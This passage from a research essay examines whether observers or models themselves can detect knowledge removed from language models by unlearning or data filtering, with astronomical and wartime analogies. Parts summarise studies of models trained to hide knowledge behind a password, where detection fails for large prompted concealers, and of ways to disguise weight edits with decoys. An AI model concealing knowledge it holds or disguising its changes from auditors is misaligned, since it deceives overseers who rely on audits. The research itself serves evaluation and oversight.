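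Neither Leventov nor the commenter tested whether isolated features would appear. To recognize one, an observer would need some idea of how many connections a forum's feature should have. A forum can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as blocking the programs that collect training text. An isolated feature would show which forum was missing, but would reveal little about its posts beyond what other sites had written about them.

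A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, described what looked like a much smaller hole in ChatGPT. The chatbot could explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but denied that OpenAI had trained it this way. The commenter called this a "memory hole" and speculated that OpenAI might have made it on purpose. A denial differs from a thin region, though, because the model gave a wrong answer when it could have given none. The commenter recognised the answer as wrong only because they knew how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

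### Uranus and Mercury

A filter that made no mistakes would catch every stray name and every moon left without its planet, but it would keep the records of Uranus's irregular motion, because those old observations never mention Neptune. An observer could tell from the motion that something is wrong, but working out what would be harder.

Before 1846, astronomers had several possible explanations for the irregularities in Uranus's motion. Gravity might depart from Newton's law that far from the Sun, a thin medium might be slowing Uranus down, an unseen moon might be pulling on it, or a comet might have hit it. Le Verrier settled on an unknown planet, but the irregularities did not fully determine its mass and distance. A heavy planet far away can disturb Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in, so he started from an assumed distance. He took it from Bode's law, a numerical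 pattern in the spacing of the known planets that fails for Neptune.

Galle found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him, but the rest of Le Verrier's reconstruction was much less accurate. Le Verrier put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is about 30, and made it roughly twice as massive as it is. His calculation was accurate enough for Galle to find the planet that year, but it would have become steadily less reliable as Neptune moved along its orbit.

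In 1859, Le Verrier reported an anomaly in Mercury's motion. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and the pull of the known planets explained all of this shift except 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. He reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. Later that year he heard from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, who said he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun's face. Le Verrier questioned him and was convinced. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

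Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, especially during solar eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. A few reported seeing it, but no one could confirm the sightings. Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing the planet existed. By 1915, astronomers had measured the discrepancy at about 43 arcseconds per century. That year, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for all of it without a new planet.

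The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was as real as the one in Uranus's, but explaining it required a better theory of gravity. Some astronomers had wrongly suspected that Newton's law was to blame for the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, but that was the correct explanation for Mercury's. If a developer removed general relativity rather than Neptune from a model, the model would still contain Mercury's unexplained motion and the story of how Le Verrier had explained a similar puzzle by predicting a planet.

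## Can an outside observer detect a removal?

Observers can often tell that a language model has undergone unlearning, sometimes from answers unrelated to the removed knowledge. But most of what they detect seems to come from the unlearning procedure rather than the missing knowledge. Researchers have compared altered models with the originals, or with the altered models' own behaviour on other questions, but not with models retrained without that knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether a model that had never learned it would show the same signs.

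### Telling an unlearned model from its original

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from four chat models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They made two versions of each model, one with representation misdirection and the other with negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO treats texts about the target as examples of bad answers and trains the model to give them a lower probability than the original model did.

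The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from a single answer whether the original or the unlearned model had written it. They trained it on answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 questions from MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam. They tested it on answers to 355 new questions from each set and 355 ordinary chatbot requests from the UltraChat collection. Both models answered every question, so guessing would be right half the time.

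Models unlearned with NPO were easy to spot, with an accuracy of about 99% or higher for every model and every type of question. For representation misdirection, accuracy depended on the model and on the question:

| Model | Hazardous questions (WMDP) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Ordinary requests (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
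| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

Even the middling accuracies could be enough in practice, because an observer can ask the same model many questions. With 65% accuracy on each answer, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99% of the time if errors were independent and equally common for both models. For Zephyr-7B, no number of ordinary requests would help much.

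Anyone who downloads a model can also read its activations. A classifier trained on the final layer's activations scored at least 98% at detecting removal by representation misdirection on all four models and all three types of question. These included the ordinary requests for which Zephyr's text did not reveal the removal.

These classifiers were trained on examples from the same model they were tested on, which an outsider with no copy of the original could not supply. So Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on one model's activations and tested them on another's. Those trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi scored between 75% and 99% on the other models, while the one trained on Llama scored between 49% and 58%. An outsider could perhaps use a detector trained on a different model, but could not rely on it.

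The team also tried to identify the forgotten subject. Given a set of questions, half of them on that subject, they could separate the two halves with over 70% accuracy, using statistics such as how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Computing one of these statistics requires the original model.

NPO damaged the models generally. Yi-34B's MMLU score fell from 72% to 42%, and the model answered an exam question about public health with a run of placeholder symbols. A model retrained without the material on weapons would probably show almost none of this damage, and it would have no trouble with the public health question.

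Representation misdirection did much less damage, lowering MMLU scores by 1 to 4 points, so its traces need another explanation. The activations suggest that the traces come from the altered layers. In Yi-34B, the researchers changed only layers 13 to 15 and found clear shifts in the activations of those layers, even on exam questions unrelated to the target. In Zephyr, they changed layers 5 to 7, and the clearest shift was in layer 7. A retrained baseline has no altered layers.

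High uncertainty about the removed subject may be a sign of removal. After representation misdirection, the entropy of Llama's next-token predictions on hazardous questions, a measure of its uncertainty, rose from 4.4 to 7.3. A model never trained on the subject might also be less certain than the original, but probably not by as much. It might even be overconfident, as Zucchet and colleagues' model was about people who weren't in its training data.

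The experiment also lacks a simpler control, a model fine-tuned on something harmless. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the classifiers' success depends on unlearning in particular rather than on any late change to the weights. Developers fine-tune almost every model they release, so an observer who treated every sign of fine-tuning as evidence of a removal would raise many false alarms.

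### Harmless questions that fail

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer meant to keep. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) define a *knowledge hole* as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the texts used for unlearning.

To find such questions, the researchers picked keywords from the harmful texts and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If a text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then discarded invalid questions and any that the harmful texts could help answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1, which usually meant the answer was gibberish or unfinished, counted as a failure.

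Researchers unlearned material about drugs, weapons and banned substances from Mistral-7B with three different methods, then tested the original and each unlearned version on 161 questions. The original failed none, while the unlearned versions failed 32%, 39% and 75%. Zephyr-7B failed 46% of 105 questions after representation misdirection had removed hazardous biology from it. One of the questions it failed was about how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.4%.

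The paper's 98.7% failure rate comes from a further search in which the researchers trained a model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. They kept only questions that had already produced gibberish. When they put a selection of these to the unlearned models again, the models failed on between 82% and 99% of them. The failures are therefore repeatable, but these rates do not measure how common failures are among harmless questions in general.

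*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect in models that take images as well as text. Its prompts ask for answers in the same form as harmful ones, such as step-by-step instructions, but on harmless topics like gardening. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 7.17 out of 10 on these tasks. After representation misdirection it averaged 1.47, although its scores on two of three standard tests were about as good as before.

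You et al. say that every existing method they tried caused this kind of collapse, but their results include an exception. One method left Qwen2.5-VL-3B's quality almost unchanged (7.13 against 7.19), though it hardly counts as a success because the model then complied with harmful requests more often than before.

A knowledge hole, as Ko and colleagues define it, is nearly always a method trace. The removed texts do not contain the missing answer, so a model trained without them should still be able to give it. The image models are an even clearer case, because a model doesn't need to have read about weapons to write instructions for planting tomatoes.

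Attempts to repair the models also suggest that these failures depend on the particular unlearning run rather than on what knowledge is missing. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one of the unlearned Mistral models on the questions it had failed, it answered the keyword questions well again, but harmful answers also returned, in 10% or 90% of cases depending on the training objective. They then tried adding failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but over three rounds the failure rate on the keyword questions went from 39% to 8%, then 65%, then 28%, and each round caused new failures elsewhere. A gap left by missing knowledge would presumably stay in the same place from one run to the next.

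Filtering too broadly could still leave real gaps in knowledge related to the target. In the Neptune example, if the developer filtered out whole documents, even a retrained baseline would know less about Uranus than it should. But it would probably answer questions about Uranus fluently, though sometimes wrongly, without the gibberish that made the gaps in these experiments easy to find.

### Finding what a model refuses to discuss

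An observer may not know what subject to ask about. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an observer could discover the target by questioning the altered model. The observer sees only the text of the answers and has no copy of the original model, but has a set of questions that were not among those removed. Some of those questions name the target, because the researchers assume that developers usually remove private facts about a person and leave the public ones. The observer therefore has to pick the right name, or pair of names, from a list of between 24 and 223.

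The team used three models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B), three unlearning methods and three standard test sets, including one about invented authors. The unlearned models tended to refuse questions about the target, and the search looked for names around which refusals clustered. When there was only one target, the search identified it in every run. Asking the same number of randomly chosen questions identified it in 19% to 85% of runs, depending on the test set.

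The search also recovered 86% to 95% of the questions the model had been trained to refuse, judged by topic. Between a third and two-fifths of the questions it proposed were false alarms. When the researchers removed two targets at once, both always ranked at the top of the list, but the search sometimes misjudged how many they had removed.

In all these cases, the observer notices and locates a removal without learning the answers. But even that can reveal too much. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that refuses a question linking a particular patient with HIV treatment. The refusal suggests that the link exists, even if the model has lost every detail of it.

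The researchers conclude that a model can hide an answer without hiding the fact that someone removed it. On one test set, the answers of models unlearned with NPO had no words in common with the removed answers, yet the search recovered 96% of the questions. The researchers call for *behavioural indistinguishability*, meaning that an observer cannot reliably tell from a model's answers whether a question falls inside the forgotten region. They argue that varying the wording of refusals is unlikely to achieve this, because the search also detects what the refusals mean and combines evidence from many questions. Refusing a wider range of questions makes the model less useful and may still leave a visible boundary.

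A retrained baseline might show the same pattern, depending on how it responds when it doesn't know an answer. If it had never read where an invented author was born, it might make up a birthplace instead of refusing. But if its developer had trained it to admit when it doesn't know something, it would decline questions about that author only because it lacked the knowledge, while still answering questions about others.

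One of the three methods, LUNAR, comes close to this case because it pushes the activations for forgotten questions towards those for questions the model cannot answer. It was also the hardest to detect. In the tests on invented authors, a simpler version of the search failed in half of its runs on Gemma-7B, mainly on models unlearned with LUNAR, though the full version succeeded on all of them. The refusals in this study are therefore mostly a trace of the method, but an honest "I don't know" could similarly reveal a gap.

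Behavioural indistinguishability is therefore a different standard from matching a retrained baseline. Suppose the filtered Neptune model answered questions about the other seven planets but replied "I don't know of a planet called Neptune" when asked about Neptune. It would behave exactly as a retrained baseline should, but an observer could still tell which questions were about the removed knowledge.

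### Marks left in the weights by an edit

Editing a single fact changes far fewer parameters than unlearning a whole subject, but the change can be more revealing. *Think You Erased It?*, a trade-press report from iHLS, describes an attack called KSTER on "locate-then-edit" methods, which find and alter the parameters most responsible for an answer.

Some linear algebra shows how such an edit can give away its subject. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters W. In the simplest kind of edit, the developer adds a matrix Δ = uvᵀ, so the output changes from Wx to

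Wx + u(v·x).

The vector v makes the change respond strongly to inputs about one subject and weakly to others, while u supplies the new answer. An observer with the weights from before and after the edit can subtract them to get Δ. Every row of Δ is a multiple of v, so the rows indicate which subject the developer edited.

According to iHLS, the attack first analyzes these rows, then searches for a prompt that fits them, which recovers the wider context of the edit. The researchers tried it on GPT-J, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 and reported high recovery rates, but the article gives no figures and mentions no control. It is therefore better evidence that such traces exist than that an observer can read them reliably. The researchers also propose adding decoy signals to disguise the edit.

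This is purely a method trace, because a developer who trains a new model from scratch produces no small update to analyse. Nearly all the weights would differ from the original's, and the difference probably wouldn't single out one subject. Most of the marks described so far show that a removal happened or roughly where, but a small update could help an observer reconstruct what the developer changed.

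### When the knowledge is only hidden

The main evidence against easy detection comes from *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026), which studied concealment rather than removal. The models still had the knowledge but answered as if they lacked it. The researchers fine-tuned some models to answer questions about a topic only when given a password, and gave others equivalent instructions in the prompt. The topics were athletes, politicians, cities, wars and philosophy.

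An auditor would not know which topic a model was hiding, so the researchers gave the detector, a small language model, short stories unrelated to any of the hidden topics. In the realistic version of the test, they trained the detector on models and hidden topics other than those it was tested on. They used Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-12B, with the unmodified models as the control, and balanced the test so that guessing would score 50%.

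The detector identified models fine-tuned to conceal knowledge with more than 95% accuracy, even on unfamiliar models and topics, but it failed in most cases on models prompted to do so. Training it on stories from the model under test helped, but its accuracy never exceeded 73%. On larger models (Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5), it did no better than chance even with this training.

According to the paper's abstract, the traces of concealment fade as models grow, and detection fails above 70 billion parameters. That applies only to concealment by prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In a separate test on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the detector recognised models fine-tuned for concealment at every size. The failure above 70 billion parameters therefore doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who altered the weights of every model they tested and tested none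 above 34 billion parameters. Neither study tested whether the traces of unlearning persist in much larger models.

People found the task hard too. Ten computer science students saw labelled examples and then judged ten stories from each kind of concealer. They were right 70% of the time for fine-tuned concealment and 64% for prompted concealment, but they often disagreed about which stories were suspicious.

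Ashok and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers in earlier unlearning studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, may succeed mainly because unlearning makes models write badly. Their own fine-tuned concealers were more repetitive than their prompted ones, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences against 314. Bad writing probably explains much of the classifiers' success with NPO. It explains less of their success with representation misdirection, since Yi-34B still answered exam questions fluently after that treatment and classifiers identified it 96% of the time.

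A concealer still has the knowledge it hides, so it has no gap. But the study does suggest that a model's short stories contain few clues to how it would answer questions about athletes. If so, a retrained baseline that lacked one narrow topic would probably write much the same stories as the original model, and an observer who read only those stories would learn nothing about the gap.

### Looking for the gap itself

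If a removal leaves no garbled text, targeted refusals or altered layers, an observer can detect mainly the model's ignorance. A retrained baseline would show the same ignorance, so it counts as a gap. Before unlearning, the four models that Chen and colleagues used scored between 65% and 81% on the biosecurity part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. A model of similar size with normal MMLU scores but only 25% on biosecurity would stand out, even if its developer had filtered the training data cleanly.

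An outsider could notice a removal without access to the original model, because other developers' models show roughly what a model of that size should know. But this comparison works only for subjects that someone thinks to test, and it works best for large ones. A broad exam could reveal that a model knew nothing about biosecurity but miss a gap about Neptune because it had no question on the planet. The comparison would also fail if every developer filtered out the same subject.

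No experiment described here tested the subtler marks, such as names without descriptions or totals that don't add up. To find out whether an observer can detect them, researchers would need pairs of models, one trained with the target knowledge and one without it, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

A single pair of models would not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers told language models apart by features such as word choice and formatting, and two models trained separately might differ in these features by chance. A classifier could then separate the two perfectly without detecting the missing knowledge. Researchers would have to train it on several pairs and test it on a different pair, which is expensive because every model has to be trained from scratch.

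## Can a model notice a gap in its own knowledge?

An outside observer can compare a model with other models, but the model itself has to judge from what it knows. To notice a gap, it would have to recognise that it knows less about a subject than it should. Noticing a removal would also require working out that someone took the missing knowledge away. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can do either for its own training. Researchers have tested some of the abilities involved, and models have mostly done badly.

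### Deliberate and innocent gaps

A model might know a paper's title and who cited it but nothing about its contents. A developer may have filtered the paper out, but there are more ordinary explanations. The publisher may charge for access, the website may block the programs that collect training text, or the page may have disappeared before anyone copied it. The paper may also have been in the training text, but too rarely for the model to learn its contents. A model probably can't easily distinguish between a fact it never read and one it read but didn't learn.

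As with the blank phone number, a gap is weaker evidence of a removal when innocent gaps are common. The conclusion also depends on how strongly the model suspected a removal beforehand. Suppose the pattern is a name with many mentions but no description. Suppose also that it appears for 80% of the subjects that developers remove and for 5% of the subjects that nobody has removed. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the model starts out believing that developers have removed 1% of subjects, then out of 10,000 subjects it expects 100 removals, 80 of which show the pattern. It also expects 495 of the other 9,900 subjects to show it for innocent reasons. Only 80 of the 575 subjects with the pattern are removals, or about 14%. In Bayes' rule, this is

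(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 14%.

If the model instead starts with a prior, or initial probability, of 30%, the same pattern gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 87%.

In both cases, the evidence multiplies the odds of a removal by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. Two models with different starting odds can therefore find the same gap, update them correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

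A second gap on the same subject would multiply the odds by 16 again, taking the cautious model from 14% to 72%, but only if the two gaps were independent. Often they aren't, because one publisher that blocks crawlers can account for thousands of missing papers. A model that lacks ten papers from one journal therefore has little more evidence than a model that lacks one. It would learn more from what the missing papers have in common. A paywall is the likelier cause if they share a publisher but cover many subjects, and a filter is likelier if they share a subject but come from many publishers.

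The 5% figure would also vary by subject. It is probably far too low for obscure papers, but it is far too high for Neptune, because so many websites describe the planet that paywalls and lost pages could hardly explain why all of them were missing. If the chance of an innocent gap about Neptune were one in ten million, the pattern would raise the probability of a removal to about 89%, even if only one developer in a million would remove a planet.

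### What a model has read about filtering

A model could acquire a higher prior from its training text, because researchers publish their filtering methods and later models may train on the papers. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, names the subject its filter targets and describes how the filter works. It also estimates that the main classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. From this, a model could learn that developers can remove text on biological threats with relatively little computation, and that at least one group has done so.

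In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give developers a reason to do more than filter training data. They trained models on text with medical knowledge filtered out, and interrupted this training with rounds of gradient ascent to suppress the same knowledge. They then measured how much medical text it took to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If methods like this spread, future models will have better grounds for suspecting that knowledge has been removed.

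Reading about filtering would give a model much more reason to suspect a removal in some subjects than in others. A model that knows developers filter text about pathogens has reason to suspect that a gap in virology was caused by filtering, but not a gap in astronomy. Even if its own developer had filtered nothing, the model might therefore suspect a removal whenever it found a part of virology it had learned badly.

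It is also unclear whether a model would apply what it has learned about other models to itself. This would take a difficult kind of out-of-context reasoning, in which the model connects a paper about filtering with a weakness in its own knowledge, perhaps when the prompt mentions neither.

### Why the gap cannot explain itself

Statisticians face a similar problem when people leave survey questions unanswered. Donald Rubin, who laid the foundations of the modern theory of missing data in the 1970s, separated the cases by why the data are missing. Let Y_obs be the values that the statistician can see, Y_mis the missing values, and R the record of which values are missing. The data are *missing at random* if

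P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs),

which means that once the statistician takes the visible values into account, the missing values make no further difference to which ones are missing. If they do make a difference, the data are *missing not at random*. People with high incomes might refuse to state their income because it is high, for instance.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they are in debt, and 60 reply, of whom 15 say yes. If the post lost the other 40 forms, about a quarter of those people are probably in debt too, for a total of about 25. If those 40 people didn't reply because they were in debt, the total is 55. If only people without debts failed to reply, it is 15. The 60 completed forms are the same in every case, so a statistician needs an assumption or further information to tell which explanation is right.

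Deliberately removed text is missing not at random, because the developer drops a document for what it says. Text behind a paywall is closer to missing at random, since whether a paper is missing depends on its publisher, and a citation usually names the journal. But a filter and a paywall can leave behind the same text about a subject, and a model that learned only from that text couldn't tell which one caused the gap. The calculation above doesn't solve this problem, because the 80%, the 5% and the prior must all come from something other than the gap, such as what the model has read about how companies collect and filter training text.

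A model with access to a search engine could investigate why a topic is missing from its knowledge, much as survey researchers sometimes visit a few of the people who did not reply. If it searched for Neptune and found thousands of free pages, some of them decades old, it could practically rule out paywalls and lost pages as reasons for the gap. But it would still need a reason to search and a name to search for. If a filter had removed every mention of Neptune from its training data, its only clue would be the odd motion of Uranus.

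### A silence in the physics journals

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from an absence of publications that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, used a visit to a university library in Voronezh to check how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and American and British journals had almost entirely stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin about this silence and urged him to start work on a uranium bomb.

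Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, partly because Leo Szilard urged them to. The Soviet government also had reports from spies in Britain, so his letter was not its only evidence.

Flyorov recognized that the silence was significant because of what he already knew. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had published the evidence for fission in January 1939, and within a year physicists had written around a hundred papers about it. As a specialist, Flyorov knew that much about fission remained to be studied and that his own discovery deserved a reply. He knew which physicists worked on fission and could see that they had stopped publishing on it. He also knew that fission might make a bomb possible, which gave governments a reason to keep the research secret. Someone without this background could have read the same journals and noticed nothing unusual.

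The war had moved many physicists to other military work, such as radar, so they would have published less anyway. This innocent explanation could account for thinner journals, but it doesn't as easily explain why one of the most active subjects in physics nearly disappeared from them while others continued.

Flyorov had read the fission papers of 1939 and 1940 before publication stopped, an advantage that a filtered model would usually lack. A filter normally removes the early papers along with the late ones, so the model never learns how much physicists used to write about the subject and would have to estimate it from traces in other texts. If a developer removed only recent work on a subject, the model's position would be closer to Flyorov's.

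### Finding what is missing from a text

A model would find what is missing more easily if it could see the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by deleting about a tenth of the lines from a document, giving the model both versions and asking it to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tests used poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from the software site GitHub. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of deleted lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that had been deleted. In the table, "thinking" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

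| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash (thinking) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Models were much better at detecting additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5. The same models scored at least 86.2 on the code changes.

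Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Each token supplies a "key", a set of numbers used to find relevant tokens in later steps of the computation. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line supplies no keys. To test this explanation, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet (without thinking), from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama-4-Maverick.

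The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model exactly where to look, which would help whether or not the explanation is right. All three models still made many mistakes with this help, so a lack of keys can't be the only cause.

Two smaller results suggest that noticing a gap without being asked would be harder. Models did worse on poems and number sequences when the instructions came after both versions of the text, so knowing in advance to look for deletions helped. Models get no such instruction during training. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and a careful removal would take out only one subject among thousands.

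These scores come from models that are now well behind the best. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website still had Gemini-2.5-flash in first place with 71.2, so it doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. In *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve all of these tasks, and a current model that can write and run code could presumably use one.

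More recent work doesn't show the model the original, which brings the task closer to noticing a gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether a language model could review a list that was supposed to contain every acceptable answer to a question. The researchers added a wrong member to some lists, deleted a correct member from others, and left some intact to measure how often the model reported each kind of error when there was none. GPT-5.1 caught wrong members much more often than it raised false alarms about them. But on sets whose full membership was known, it reported planted omissions about as often as it reported omissions in complete lists. On lists built from WordNet, a database of English words, it did worse, adding wrong members more often than it restored missing ones.

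GPT-5.1 presumably knew many of the members it failed to restore, whereas a model with a gap wouldn't know the missing item at all. The comparison with false alarms also matters for any test of noticing, because a model that labels every list incomplete will be right whenever a list is incomplete.

Checking expected items one by one seems to help models notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied models that look for errors in clinical notes written by AI. A panel upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses that the models reported, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. The researchers also ran an automated search for better instructions, and the winning ones had the model go through the expected items in turn and check whether each was present, instead of searching for what was absent.

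A model could check its own knowledge for gaps. The Neptune model might list the eight planets that its training text mentions, try to give the diameter and orbit of each, and find that it couldn't for one. But it would have to recognise that it didn't know that planet's diameter, and models often give a number anyway.

### Familiar names with no facts behind them

A dangling reference is somewhat like the "missing line" marker, because the name shows where the description should have been. Whether the name helps the model depends on what happens inside the network when the model reads a name it has often seen but knows nothing about.

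Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features, to look for features that respond to only one group.

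Researchers found features in the models' middle layers that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features worked for all four kinds of name tested. On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features responded more often than the known-name ones. The training data probably didn't cover most of these songs, and no one had altered the models afterwards to remove knowledge. A network can therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar without any trace of a removal procedure.

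These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss.

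The model's reports about itself were less reliable. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names. A model may therefore represent a name internally as unfamiliar and still answer that it knows it.

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by Anthropic, traced how a familiar name can lead to an invented answer. When a user asks this model a question, features that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default, but features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because nothing about the name suppresses the default. When researchers strengthened the known-answer features, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

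The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently answered because it recognised the name, even though it didn't know the answer. This is a single case, and the researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to change the model's behaviour, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

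Something similar could easily happen with "Neptune" if the developer removed the descriptions but left thousands of passing mentions. The familiar-name features would probably respond, and a question about the planet's diameter would get a confident guess. A question about an asteroid that the text mentions only twice would be more likely to get the answer "I don't know."

If this is right, the more often leftover mentions of a name appear, the easier it is for an outsider to see that its description is missing, and the less likely the model is to classify the name as unknown. But neither team tested names that appeared often in training without the model learning anything about them. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could answer questions about them, and those it could answer questions about were presumably also the most frequent in training. Their features might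 respond to familiarity, to stored facts or to both. Dangling references could separate the two, because the name is familiar but the facts about it are missing.

Unlearning after training could make a gap harder for the model to notice. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that representation misdirection, an unlearning method, lowered a model's internal signal of recognition to about the level for things it had never known. The model would not be able to use that signal, at least, to tell knowledge it had lost from knowledge it never had.

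A developer can train a model to say that it does not know about the material targeted for removal. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes this for models that take images as well as text, partly because unlearning can otherwise lead them to make things up. But the model would then decline because it was trained to, so its answer would not be evidence that it had noticed a gap.

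### How to test a model directly

A direct test would need training text with deliberate gaps. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) made something close to this to study whether a model that learns a fact in English can then state it in Persian. They further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, after removing the evidence for 500 facts in several ways.

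In one version, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of these facts, such as Albert Einstein. In another, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name but conveyed none of the facts, to create dangling references. For a control version, they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about the subjects. In the mildest version, they deleted only sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics. This removed 0.61% of the text but not all signs of the facts.

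Oji and colleagues tested what the models could recall, and did not ask whether they noticed that anything was missing. Their models had also read about many of the same subjects in English, so the gap was only in one language. To test noticing, researchers could train at least four models from scratch:

- one on the complete text
- one without the descriptions of certain subjects, but with their names left in
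- one without the text of certain publishers, to create innocent gaps
- one with a similar amount of text missing at random

They would then show each model the same list of names, drawn from the removed subjects and from others that are well known, obscure or invented. Each model would have to pick the ones it knows less about than it would expect, and explain why. They would measure noticing by how much more often the filtered model picked the removed subjects than the model trained on the complete text did. If the filtered model picked them 60% of the time and the other model 55%, the filtered model would mostly be reacting to the kind of subject, not to the gap. If the figures were 60% and 10%, the filtered model would have noticed something. If it then attributed the gap to a filter no more often than the model with innocent gaps did, it would have noticed the gap but not the removal.

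The researchers could also train each model with and without published papers about filtering. If the reasoning about priors is right, models trained on those papers would flag the same gap as a possible removal more often. They would probably also flag more subjects that nobody had removed.

Asking a model whether someone has removed its knowledge of Neptune gives away the answer, and a model that leans towards "yes" would appear to have noticed the gap. A stricter test would be to ask the model for a table of the planets and see whether it says, unprompted, that it can't fill in one of the rows. Researchers should run both tests with and without written reasoning, since a model might find a gap only by going through its knowledge item by item.

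As with the tests for outside observers, the main obstacle is cost, because a model with 572 million parameters is probably too small to answer these questions sensibly and a larger one would be needed. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* would be cheaper to start with, but their filter removed whole documents, which probably left fewer references to the missing material. A model trained on a broad range of text might also guess that their target had been removed, even without detecting a gap. A harmless subject that no developer would think of removing, such as a planet, would make a better test.

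## Can a model work out what is missing?

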